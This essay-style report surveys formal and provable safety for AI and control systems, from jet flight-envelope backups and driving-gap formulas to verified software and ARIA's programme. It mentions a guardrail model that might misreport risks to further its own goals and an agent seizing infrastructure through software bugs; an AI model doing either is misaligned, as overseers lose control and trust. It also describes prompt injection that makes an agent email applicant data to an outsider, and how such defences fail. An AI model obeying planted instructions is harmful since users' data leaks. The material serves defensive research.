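command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

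The constant β sets how abruptly control passes to the backup. λ is almost zero far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

In flights over California in September 2024, pilots tried to break through altitude limits and a virtual fence. The jet stayed inside both, and the system passed all 14 test points. The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its actuators respond in a more complicated way than in the model. The model also represented the jet as a point mass and left out wind.

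The system gave the pilot less freedom. Near the altitude floor, it intervened earlier than it needed to, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A stronger response would have damped the bobbing by taking away more of the pilot's control. Singletary and colleagues do not report how much this loss of freedom would hinder a real mission.

### The price of a safe distance

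For road traffic, it is possible to calculate the cost of caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. One of them gives the minimum gap behind a car travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

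If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second before it brakes. It then needs another 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 56.25. The gap therefore has to be 79.1 metres. If each car is 5 metres long, the lane can carry 3,600 × 30 / (79.1 + 5), or about 1,280, cars an hour.

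| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 135 m | 770 |

Raising b, the braking the company promises for its own car, from 4 to 6 metres per second squared nearly doubles the capacity of the road. The company can raise b by fitting better brakes, and has to lower it on ice. B is an assumption about how hard other cars can brake. Removing the limit on B means treating every car ahead as if it might stop dead, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. But setting B too low is dangerous, because if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the necessary gap is 90 metres, and a car that kept only 79 could hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, since the values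 determine what drivers may expect of one another.

A proof by induction shows that a car following the rule never hits the one in front. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen in that interval, and the next interval starts from a safe gap. The car can check its distance from each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, so it needs little computation even in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since proved this part of the model safe in a theorem prover.

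The guarantee is that the car won't cause an accident, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the car could rule this out only by staying in the parking lot.

### Agents that read untrusted text

Control theorists have tried to extend these ideas to language models. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a safe set for an AI agent as the states from which some policy can still avoid failure. It describes those states in the agent's learned internal representation, and nobody has a checked world model for that representation. Computer security offers a firmer starting point, because a program can track where data came from without understanding what the data mean.

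The threat is indirect prompt injection, where an agent reads text in which an attacker has hidden instructions, as in Kumar and Jha's example of the news story. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, defends against it by separating decisions about what to do from the handling of untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

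1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against security policies before each tool call.

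Suppose a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, and one database entry contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction may corrupt the summary, but it can't add an email to a program that already exists. This holds even if neither language model is trustworthy.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to three agents, one to coordinate, one to query the database and one to send messages. The coordinator pasted the tainted summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the instruction as a trusted request and emailed the data to the outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends data between agents through a separate channel and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

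They measured both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with 949 attack attempts for each model and defence. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
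| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without CaMeL, the five models completed an average of 72 per cent of the tasks in this test when there was no attack. CaMeL reduced that substantially, though by less for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

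Most of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner must write the program before seeing any data. If a record is missing information, an ordinary agent can decide to look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner foresaw the gap. Better planners foresee more, which probably explains why stronger models lose less. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which notes that the programs CaMeL generates are usually longer than what an ordinary agent writes to choose a tool.

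GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL would have reduced its ability with no measurable gain in security. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before.

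It does depend on the interpreter, which has a known flaw. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email contains the word "yes". If the word is missing, the interpreter can label x as trusted even though its value depends on the email. Untrusted text can also determine which of the planner's branches a program takes. Without a policy on data, a corrupted summary still reaches Julie. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no such policies, so their figures don't include the effect of enforcing any. Each rule enforced by ordinary code covers a specific kind of requirement, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) says it is unclear whether the existing rules cover what real deployments need.

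### Guardrails that estimate risk

All the limits so far rely on a rule or model that someone wrote down or estimated in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail for cases where it is uncertain which theory of the world is correct. The guardrail assigns probabilities to many theories, updates them as data arrive, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm.

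To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that theory. For example:

| Theory | Probability | Fraction of running total | Predicted risk of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

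Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.1. With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps theories A and B, finds a worst-case risk of 0.05 and allows the action. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and blocks the action. Averaging over all three theories gives a risk of 0.071, which is also below the limit.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This holds only if the true theory is on the list and the guardrail calculates the probabilities correctly.

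They tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent could play up to 25 times, but the machine exploded and ended the game if a single payout exceeded a threshold. High rewards were therefore dangerous, as they might be for a company whose most profitable options harm people. Over 10,000 games per setting:

- With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused anything. The agent earned more but often died, and with a loose risk limit it died so early that its earnings fell again.
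- With α close to 0, the guardrail refused almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little.
- In between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem applies at low, cautious values of α. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a few odd theories that fit the data may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions.

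Even a guardrail using the true theory let the agent die often when the limit was a 10 per cent risk of death per play. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of dying. Keeping the risk for a whole game below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per play.

A guardrail that learns might also acquire goals of its own and misreport risks to further them. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing a predictor meant to avoid this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the predictor only to explain a fixed body of data, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The training data also distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true", so that the predictor treats human goals as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. Before the system releases an answer or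 an agent acts, the predictor estimates how much the answer or action would raise the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. The system blocks it if the increase exceeds a threshold.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with this guardrail in place. The main assumptions are that dangerous predictors are rare, since they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training favours them. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so the guardrail can still allow hazards that the data don't reveal. The paper only lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, so the design isn't yet complete enough to measure how many useful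 actions the guardrail would refuse.

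## What verified software costs

The shields, interpreters and monitors that limit an unverified model are programs too, and a bug in any of them can undo the guarantee it provides. Many advocates of provable safety would therefore build as much of an AI system as possible, including the software it runs on, from code that has been proved correct. Such code may run more slowly than ordinary code, and it usually takes more work to produce. Until recently, the extra work was by far the bigger drawback.

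### Running speed

A checker reads a proof before the program runs, so the proof doesn't slow the program down. It can even make the program faster. Suppose the hospital robot keeps its last 100 distance readings in a list. Before every access, many programming languages check that the requested position exists, because a wrong one could expose or overwrite other data. If a proof shows that the position is always valid, the compiler can leave out the check.

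Verified programs lose speed mainly because programmers avoid designs that are hard to reason about. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. They ran it on a single processor core with interrupts mostly switched off, so that they had to consider few ways in which operations could interleave. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles. A comparable unverified kernel took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with its ordinary C code. The proof didn't yet cover seL4's fast message code, but the team verified that code later.

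CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that programs compiled with it ran about 7 per cent slower than those compiled with the standard compiler, GCC, at GCC's first optimisation level, and 12 per cent slower at the second. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, partly because its developers have to prove each one correct.

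In cryptography, verified code can be faster than the code it replaces. According to Cryspen, the older HACL* library includes optimised versions of most modern algorithms, and Firefox and Linux both use code generated from it. In 2024, Amazon engineers reported that verified assembly code let their Graviton2 processors produce 33 to 94 per cent more RSA signatures per second, depending on key length. Cryptographic routines are short and have exact mathematical definitions, so engineers can rearrange the instructions in ways that would otherwise be too risky and rely on the proof to catch mistakes.

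AI agents can also write fast verified software. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, had agents write the fastest possible program for FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" multiples of both. They produced 1,053 lines of assembly code and a Lean theorem that covers every byte of the output with up to 64 threads. The program printed 334 gigabytes a second in its slowest run, compared with the human record of 224. Gopinathan reports that it also beat the fastest human-written program on the same machine. However, few useful programs can be specified in one sentence, as FizzBuzz can.

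### Person-years of proof

seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20 more and some 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a million lines of C would need about 2,300 person-years.

Repeating the work would take less effort, since nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable methods and tools. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of similar size to take eight person-years, including the proof, about twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 76 per cent were proof.

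These projects needed specialists. Cryspen recounts that researchers and PhD students wrote the HACL* source over many years, in a restricted language designed for verification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) adds that people had to redo much of the proof when requirements changed. This made verification a poor fit for software that changes every week.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

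In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The specifications came from tests that already existed. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Claude and its developers turned these tests into theorems about compiled programs. For each of 239 test programs, the theorem is:

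for every input x smaller than 64 MB: the program exits normally on x

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers expected to always hold). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

Because the theorem concerns the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. The theorem does depend on a world model, which is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux functions the program calls. RISC-V is an open processor design, much simpler than the x86 design used in most servers. The model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and no libraries that load while it runs. A fault in the real processor or a clash between threads could still cause a crash.

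The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Keles's figure of a billion lines may include abandoned attempts.

The effort isn't directly comparable with seL4's. Klein and colleagues proved that their kernel does what it should, whereas an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could pass the no-crash theorem. The count of 123 libraries also leaves out failed attempts. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of other programs that Claude couldn't verify, and some programs had to be changed before they could be verified. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including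 a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Claude did prove some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could itself be wrong, so it helps that the developers also compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

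### Signal and x86

Other teams soon extended the approach to the processors people use most. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library compiled into it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with guidance from human experts. One proved program doesn't yet show how much the method will cost at a larger scale.

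*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) covers more than proofs that software won't crash. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the library behind Signal, as compiled for the processor family that most phones use. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes secret again some time after keys are stolen.

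An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, other agents searched for proofs, and Lean accepted only proofs of the approved specifications. This produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody had altered Signal's code to make it easier to verify, so verification did not slow Signal down or remove any features.

People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of seL4's C code. The processor description can be reused for other programs. But the text can also contain mistakes like the wrong constant in ML-KEM, and people probably now do more work checking it than finding the proofs.

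### Does verification now save effort?

Hickey goes further, claiming that verification saves more work than it adds when AI agents write the code. Agents can write code much faster than a person can review it, and they make mistakes confidently. If a proof checker rejects every faulty proof, the person only has to review the designs and the theorems.

In one project, Hickey directed five Claude agents for five weeks on consumer subscriptions. They produced over 320,000 lines of Lean, mostly number theory, along with a small verified compiler, a task scheduler, and a RISC-V processor design. Hickey reviewed no proofs. During the last 4.86 days, a meter recorded 28 million output tokens and about 57,000 new lines of Lean. Hickey worked for roughly 37 hours in that period, which comes to about 1,500 lines per hour of human attention.

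The totals work out to 493 tokens per line, but Hickey gives 376. They also exclude the work on the headline theorems, all of which the agents had finished before metering began. "Verified" also means different things at different layers. In the processor design submitted in August, Lean code with checked proofs generated 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and agents wrote the design for the other 614 directly. The physical chip isn't due until May 2027.

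More importantly, nobody did the same work without verification, so the project is not evidence that verification saved any effort. Hickey tried to measure the cost of verified work relative to unverified work, but withdrew the ratio the same day because it changed by a factor of 52 between runs. In one of the three runs, verified work cost between 10 and 100 times as much, which the original claim had ruled out.

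Hickey, the paper's only author, is a specialist who once helped build a proof system, and accepts that the results may not carry over to other people. The argument is plausible for code that no human would otherwise review. It is much less clear that proofs would save anything for a hospital that buys a robot with a few thousand lines of well-tested control code.

### The software around a model

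A language model in use is a set of trained weights surrounded by ordinary software. Proofs of comparable programs give some idea of how much of that software could be verified:

| Part of the system | Closest existing work | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | seL4, fully proved | Device drivers and applications, which run outside the kernel |
| Compiler | CompCert, mostly proved | Whether the program being compiled is right |
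| Encrypted connections | Signal's library, with key properties proved | What the people at either end do with the messages |
| Code for graphics processors | A formal description of their instructions, under way | Whether the model's answers are any good |
| Trained weights | Local robustness of small networks | Almost everything people care about |

The work on graphics processors is quite recent. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the company SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, in Lean so that engineers can prove PTX programs correct. Fonseca also describes an agent from the company Harmonic that proved that a faster version of a library for very large numbers is equivalent to the original.

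Exact equivalence would be too strict for much of the code that runs a neural network, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 32-bit format, which can't represent 100,000,001, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0. Subtracting first gives the right answer, 1. Fast programs for graphics processors reorder long sums so that many parts of the chip can work at once. A specification that fixed the order would rule out the fastest programs, while one that allowed any order would need a sound bound on the rounding error. Someone would then have to decide how much error is acceptable, and even a small error can change the model's next word when two words are almost equally likely.

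Verified infrastructure is most valuable when the goal concerns the infrastructure itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that protect a trained model from theft or tampering by the most capable governments. These facilities would divide their computers into separate zones, connect some of them through devices that let data pass in only one direction, and use formally verified protocols between zones. Given some assumptions about the hardware, it is reasonable to try to prove that the model's weights never leave the building over the network. Verifying the data centre would not prove that the model never gives dangerous advice, because a perfectly verified data centre would run a dangerous model as correctly as a safe one.

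### Turning a trained network into a program

Replacing a neural network with ordinary code might make it possible to prove things about what the network has learned. Tegmark proposes training a network on a task, using another AI system to work out the algorithm the network learned, and then rewriting that algorithm as a program that people can verify.

Eric Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, automated the extraction step for small tasks in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They used recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, works roughly as follows:

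1. Train the smallest recurrent network that can do the task.
2. Look for a pattern in its hidden states. If they fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid, replace each with whole numbers.
3. Make a table of the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the table, and write it out as a Python program.

Tegmark's example is adding two binary numbers, starting from the right. At each position the network reads one digit from each number, a and b. All it has to remember is the carry c, so two states are enough. The new carry c′ and the output digit s are

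c′ = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

s = a + b + c − 2c′

For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal), the first and second positions each give s = 0 with a carry. The final carry makes the answer 100, which is 4.

Tegmark and a colleague then proved in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, that the extracted program adds all numbers correctly, including those far longer than any in the training data. The natural proof uses an invariant. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input, and S the number formed by the k output digits so far. Then after k steps

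S + c · 2ᵏ = A + B

This holds at the start, when everything is zero. The next step adds s · 2ᵏ to S and replaces the carry term c · 2ᵏ with c′ · 2ᵏ⁺¹. Since s + 2c′ = a + b + c, the left side grows by (a + b) · 2ᵏ, and so does the right side.

The proof covers only the extracted program. The network might still fail on very long numbers, but that doesn't matter if the program replaces it.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network could learn, and it solved 32. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't, so together they solved 43. In 2024 this was a good argument for extracting programs from trained networks, because MIPS didn't depend on a similar program having been published. Language models have since become much better at programming, and could probably write most of the 62 programs without a network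 to study.

Extraction would therefore be most useful, but also hardest, where a network has learned something that neither people nor language models can write down. MIPS requires hidden states that reduce to a few whole numbers, whereas the internal states of a large language model contain thousands of values with no such pattern. OpenAI's sparse models are easier to read, but researchers have extracted circuits from them only for simple tasks, and without proofs.

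Tegmark thinks the problem may be smaller than it looks, because most of a language model's parameters seem to store facts. If so, one could move the facts into a database and extract only the algorithms that use them. Nobody has separated a large model in this way. Even if somebody did, a proof of the algorithms wouldn't show that the facts were true.

The Dafny proof also relied on an exact definition of addition. There is no such definition of "person" against which to verify a program extracted from the hospital robot's vision system. Engineers reviewing the code might notice, for example, that it overlooks people in wheelchairs, but their review would not verify the program.

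## Whether verified systems can compete

Engineers can already verify a good deal of the software around an AI model, but whether anyone will sell AI built this way depends partly on what their rivals sell. The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Strong guarantees require restricted designs or conservative checks.
2. Restricted designs and conservative checks reduce capability on tasks people pay for.
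3. Developers who face competition won't accept the reduction.
4. Guarantees will therefore not cover the systems that matter most.

Each premise is true of some systems. The conclusion needs all of them to be true of the same ones.

### Guarantees that leave capability alone

Image classifiers support the first premise, because networks trained for certification label ordinary pictures less accurately than unconstrained ones. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a language model with a few billion parameters, very small by current standards, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, so a developer who insists on a proof about the weights has to give up large language models altogether.

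Tegmark would avoid this by having a powerful AI system write ordinary software along with a proof, so that people deploy the software instead of the network. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports such software but doubts that it will outperform machine learning where machine learning is strongest. Whatever the software can't do would still need other safety work. That doubt seems right for vision, where nobody can write down what a person looks like. It is less clearly right elsewhere, because AI agents can now write programs that few people would have the patience for, such as Gopinathan's record-breaking FizzBuzz.

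A guarantee also doesn't always require writing the skill itself as software. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. A short verified program could therefore check every move of an unverified chess engine and block only the illegal ones, so the engine would play as well as before. Likewise, Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of Signal's library without requiring changes to the code.

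So the first premise does not always hold. Guarantees reduce capability when the available check only roughly approximates the property people care about. For example, the hospital robot slows down for everyone within 4.5 metres because it can't predict who will step into its path.

### What a buyer would give up

Suppose an unverified system does work worth v a day and has a daily probability p of causing an accident that costs the buyer L. A verified system loses a share c of the work but has a lower accident probability q. If both cost the same to buy, the buyer is better off with the verified system when

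(p − q)L > cv

Suppose the hospital robot's work is worth £1,000 a day and verification reduces that by 15 per cent, or £150. If an injured patient would cost the hospital £3 million, the verified robot is the better choice as long as it lowers the daily risk of injury by more than 1 in 20,000. If a company uses AI to write advertisements and a bad mistake costs £500, verification that also costs £150 a day would have to lower the daily risk of such a mistake by more than 30 percentage points.

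The second premise therefore matters much more for advertisements than for hospitals. CaMeL lowered the success rate of the two strongest models by about 13 percentage points on industrial maintenance tasks. An advertising company would probably refuse that trade, but a bank whose agents read emails from strangers might accept it.

In some sectors, an uncertified product can't be sold. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally rigorous safety certification, and argue that equally safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. A verified controller in such a sector competes with whatever operators use now, so it could be the best product on the market even if it captured only half the benefit of unconstrained AI.

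Dalrymple and colleagues also give an example from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Few people would now say that load calculations put bridge builders at a competitive disadvantage. Bridge builders had an easier job, though, because steel is much more predictable than people.

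Buyers can also want safety without wanting a formal proof of it. If the hospital can get the risk low enough through testing and a good maintenance contract, it has no reason to give up £150 a day for a proof.

### Pressure from rivals

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A month earlier, Philstar (2026) had reported that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped.

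These statements are about the pace of development, not verification. But a developer who gave up 15 per cent of a model's usefulness to obtain a proof would be in a similar position, so the statements are reasonable evidence for the third premise.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the cost of verification can be spread over many systems, which gives developers less reason to cut corners. If specifications and verification tools cost F to develop and verifying each further system costs m, the average cost over n systems is

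F/n + m

Based on figures for the seL4 microkernel, reusing earlier verification work would cut the effort of building a verified kernel from more than five times that of an ordinary one to about twice. Reuse wouldn't cut it further, because each kernel still needs work of its own, however many projects share the rest. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, which probably matters more than reuse.

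How much a developer can reuse also depends on what they verified. A shield around a model still works after the developer retrains the model, but a developer who wants a better certified image classifier has to train and certify a new one. Reuse also doesn't restore any performance lost to verification.

If the tools are public, a company that pays F to develop them saves its rivals money too, which is a good argument for having a government pay instead. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is doing this, and releases its verification tools as open source.

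AI companies might want such tools anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed ARIA's work on the subject, says that these companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on. A proof checker gives useful feedback for this training because it is much harder to game than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. Developers would then adopt verification tools to make their models more capable. The recent proofs about existing software libraries suggest that this is already happening, but learning to write proofs does not make a model itself any easier to verify.

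Certificates could also help rivals make agreements. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which were ratified largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. A company can check a rival's proof without trusting the rival, but it would still need a way to confirm that the rival was running the system the proof describes.

### A tool in a loop

Some advocates of verification hope that people can manage with verified tools and do without generally capable AI agents. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable. Once a company releases a general-purpose tool, somebody else can:

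1. ask it which action would be best
2. have it write the answer as commands for a robot
3. run the commands, report the result to the tool and start again

Only a trivial loop separates the tool from an agent, and a proof about the tool doesn't cover what the loop does with the tool's answers.

This argument is convincing for tools that can answer any question. It doesn't apply to narrow ones, since a sorting program in a loop only produces more sorted lists. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. In a loop, it would mostly produce more theorems. But many of the most valuable tools are general, and a loop turns those into capable agents. Whoever writes the loop could add a shield, but has the same competitive reasons as everyone else to leave it out.

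The pessimistic conclusion is therefore probably right about the most capable general-purpose systems, at least for now. It is less alarming than it sounds, because verified components can protect people from unverified systems. Dalrymple and colleagues particularly emphasise securing water supplies, power grids, dams and other critical infrastructure. If a power station's software provably accepts commands only from authorised operators, an AI agent can't take control by exploiting a bug in that software, however capable the agent is, though it could still trick an operator. They also suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that have a remote off switch. A verified off switch would be useful even if the model running on the chip was completely opaque.

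### Requiring safety bounds by law

Tegmark proposes to change the competition by making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) without at least a quantitative bound on its safety. Tegmark compares this to drug law, which forbids companies from selling a drug without figures on how many patients will have side effects. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

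Such a law would address the third premise, since a developer wouldn't lose customers to unverified rivals if nobody could legally sell an unverified system. It would also correct a distortion in the buyer's calculation. L includes only the buyer's own costs, but much of the harm from a very capable AI system could fall on people who never bought it. If the hospital had to pay only a tenth of the £3 million, it would choose the verified robot only if doing so lowered the daily risk by more than 1 in 2,000.

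The law would have to specify which side effects the bound covers. Drug regulators can count strokes and rashes in a trial, but there is no agreed list of side effects for a general-purpose AI system. Tegmark would accept a quantitative bound where a provable one isn't available, so statistical evidence might be enough. If no developer could produce a credible bound of either kind, the law would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that, but it wouldn't make verified systems more competitive. The law also wouldn't bind developers in countries that didn't adopt it, unless those countries joined an agreement.

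### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme comes closest to a direct test of the competition argument. When the programme launched in April 2024, The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA wanted guarantees comparable to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

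In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world effects of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within an agreed specification. The most capable existing models would help write the world model and search for proofs. Developers would also adapt one of these models into a controller that is easier to verify, and a more cautious backup would take over whenever verification failed.

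Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to refute a sceptical claim:

| Part | Claim to refute | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | Provably safe systems wouldn't be economically competitive | A learned controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
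| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that relies on one in production | ARIA redirected it to start with cybersecurity |

The planned applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and running clinical trials. Dalrymple looked for areas that scientists already understood well and where unreliability was holding back the use of AI. These conditions favour verified systems, so success would have shown only that they can compete in some markets.

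Dalrymple also didn't expect guaranteed systems to match unconstrained AI across the whole economy. The goal was to show that they could deliver more than 5 per cent of its potential value, and that within 15 years they could make society resilient enough to release the rest safely. In an appendix, Dalrymple models this as a game between two developers. Let α₀ be the share of unconstrained AI's value that guaranteed systems deliver during a waiting period of T years, after which everyone gets the full value. If money loses value at 5.33 per cent a year, so that γ = 1/1.0533, the share they keep overall is

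α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)

With T = 10 and α₀ = 0.169, this comes to about 0.66. The developers lose only a third of the total, because most of the value comes after the first ten years.

If both developers use only guaranteed systems, each can therefore expect about 0.66, ignoring any remaining risk of an accident. A developer who breaks the agreement almost certainly wins the race, which is worth 1. But Dalrymple assumes a 50 per cent chance that unconstrained AI causes an accident that destroys all the value, so breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.5, and neither developer gains by doing so first. If one has already broken it, the other does better to race as well, so each has to trust the other to keep the agreement.

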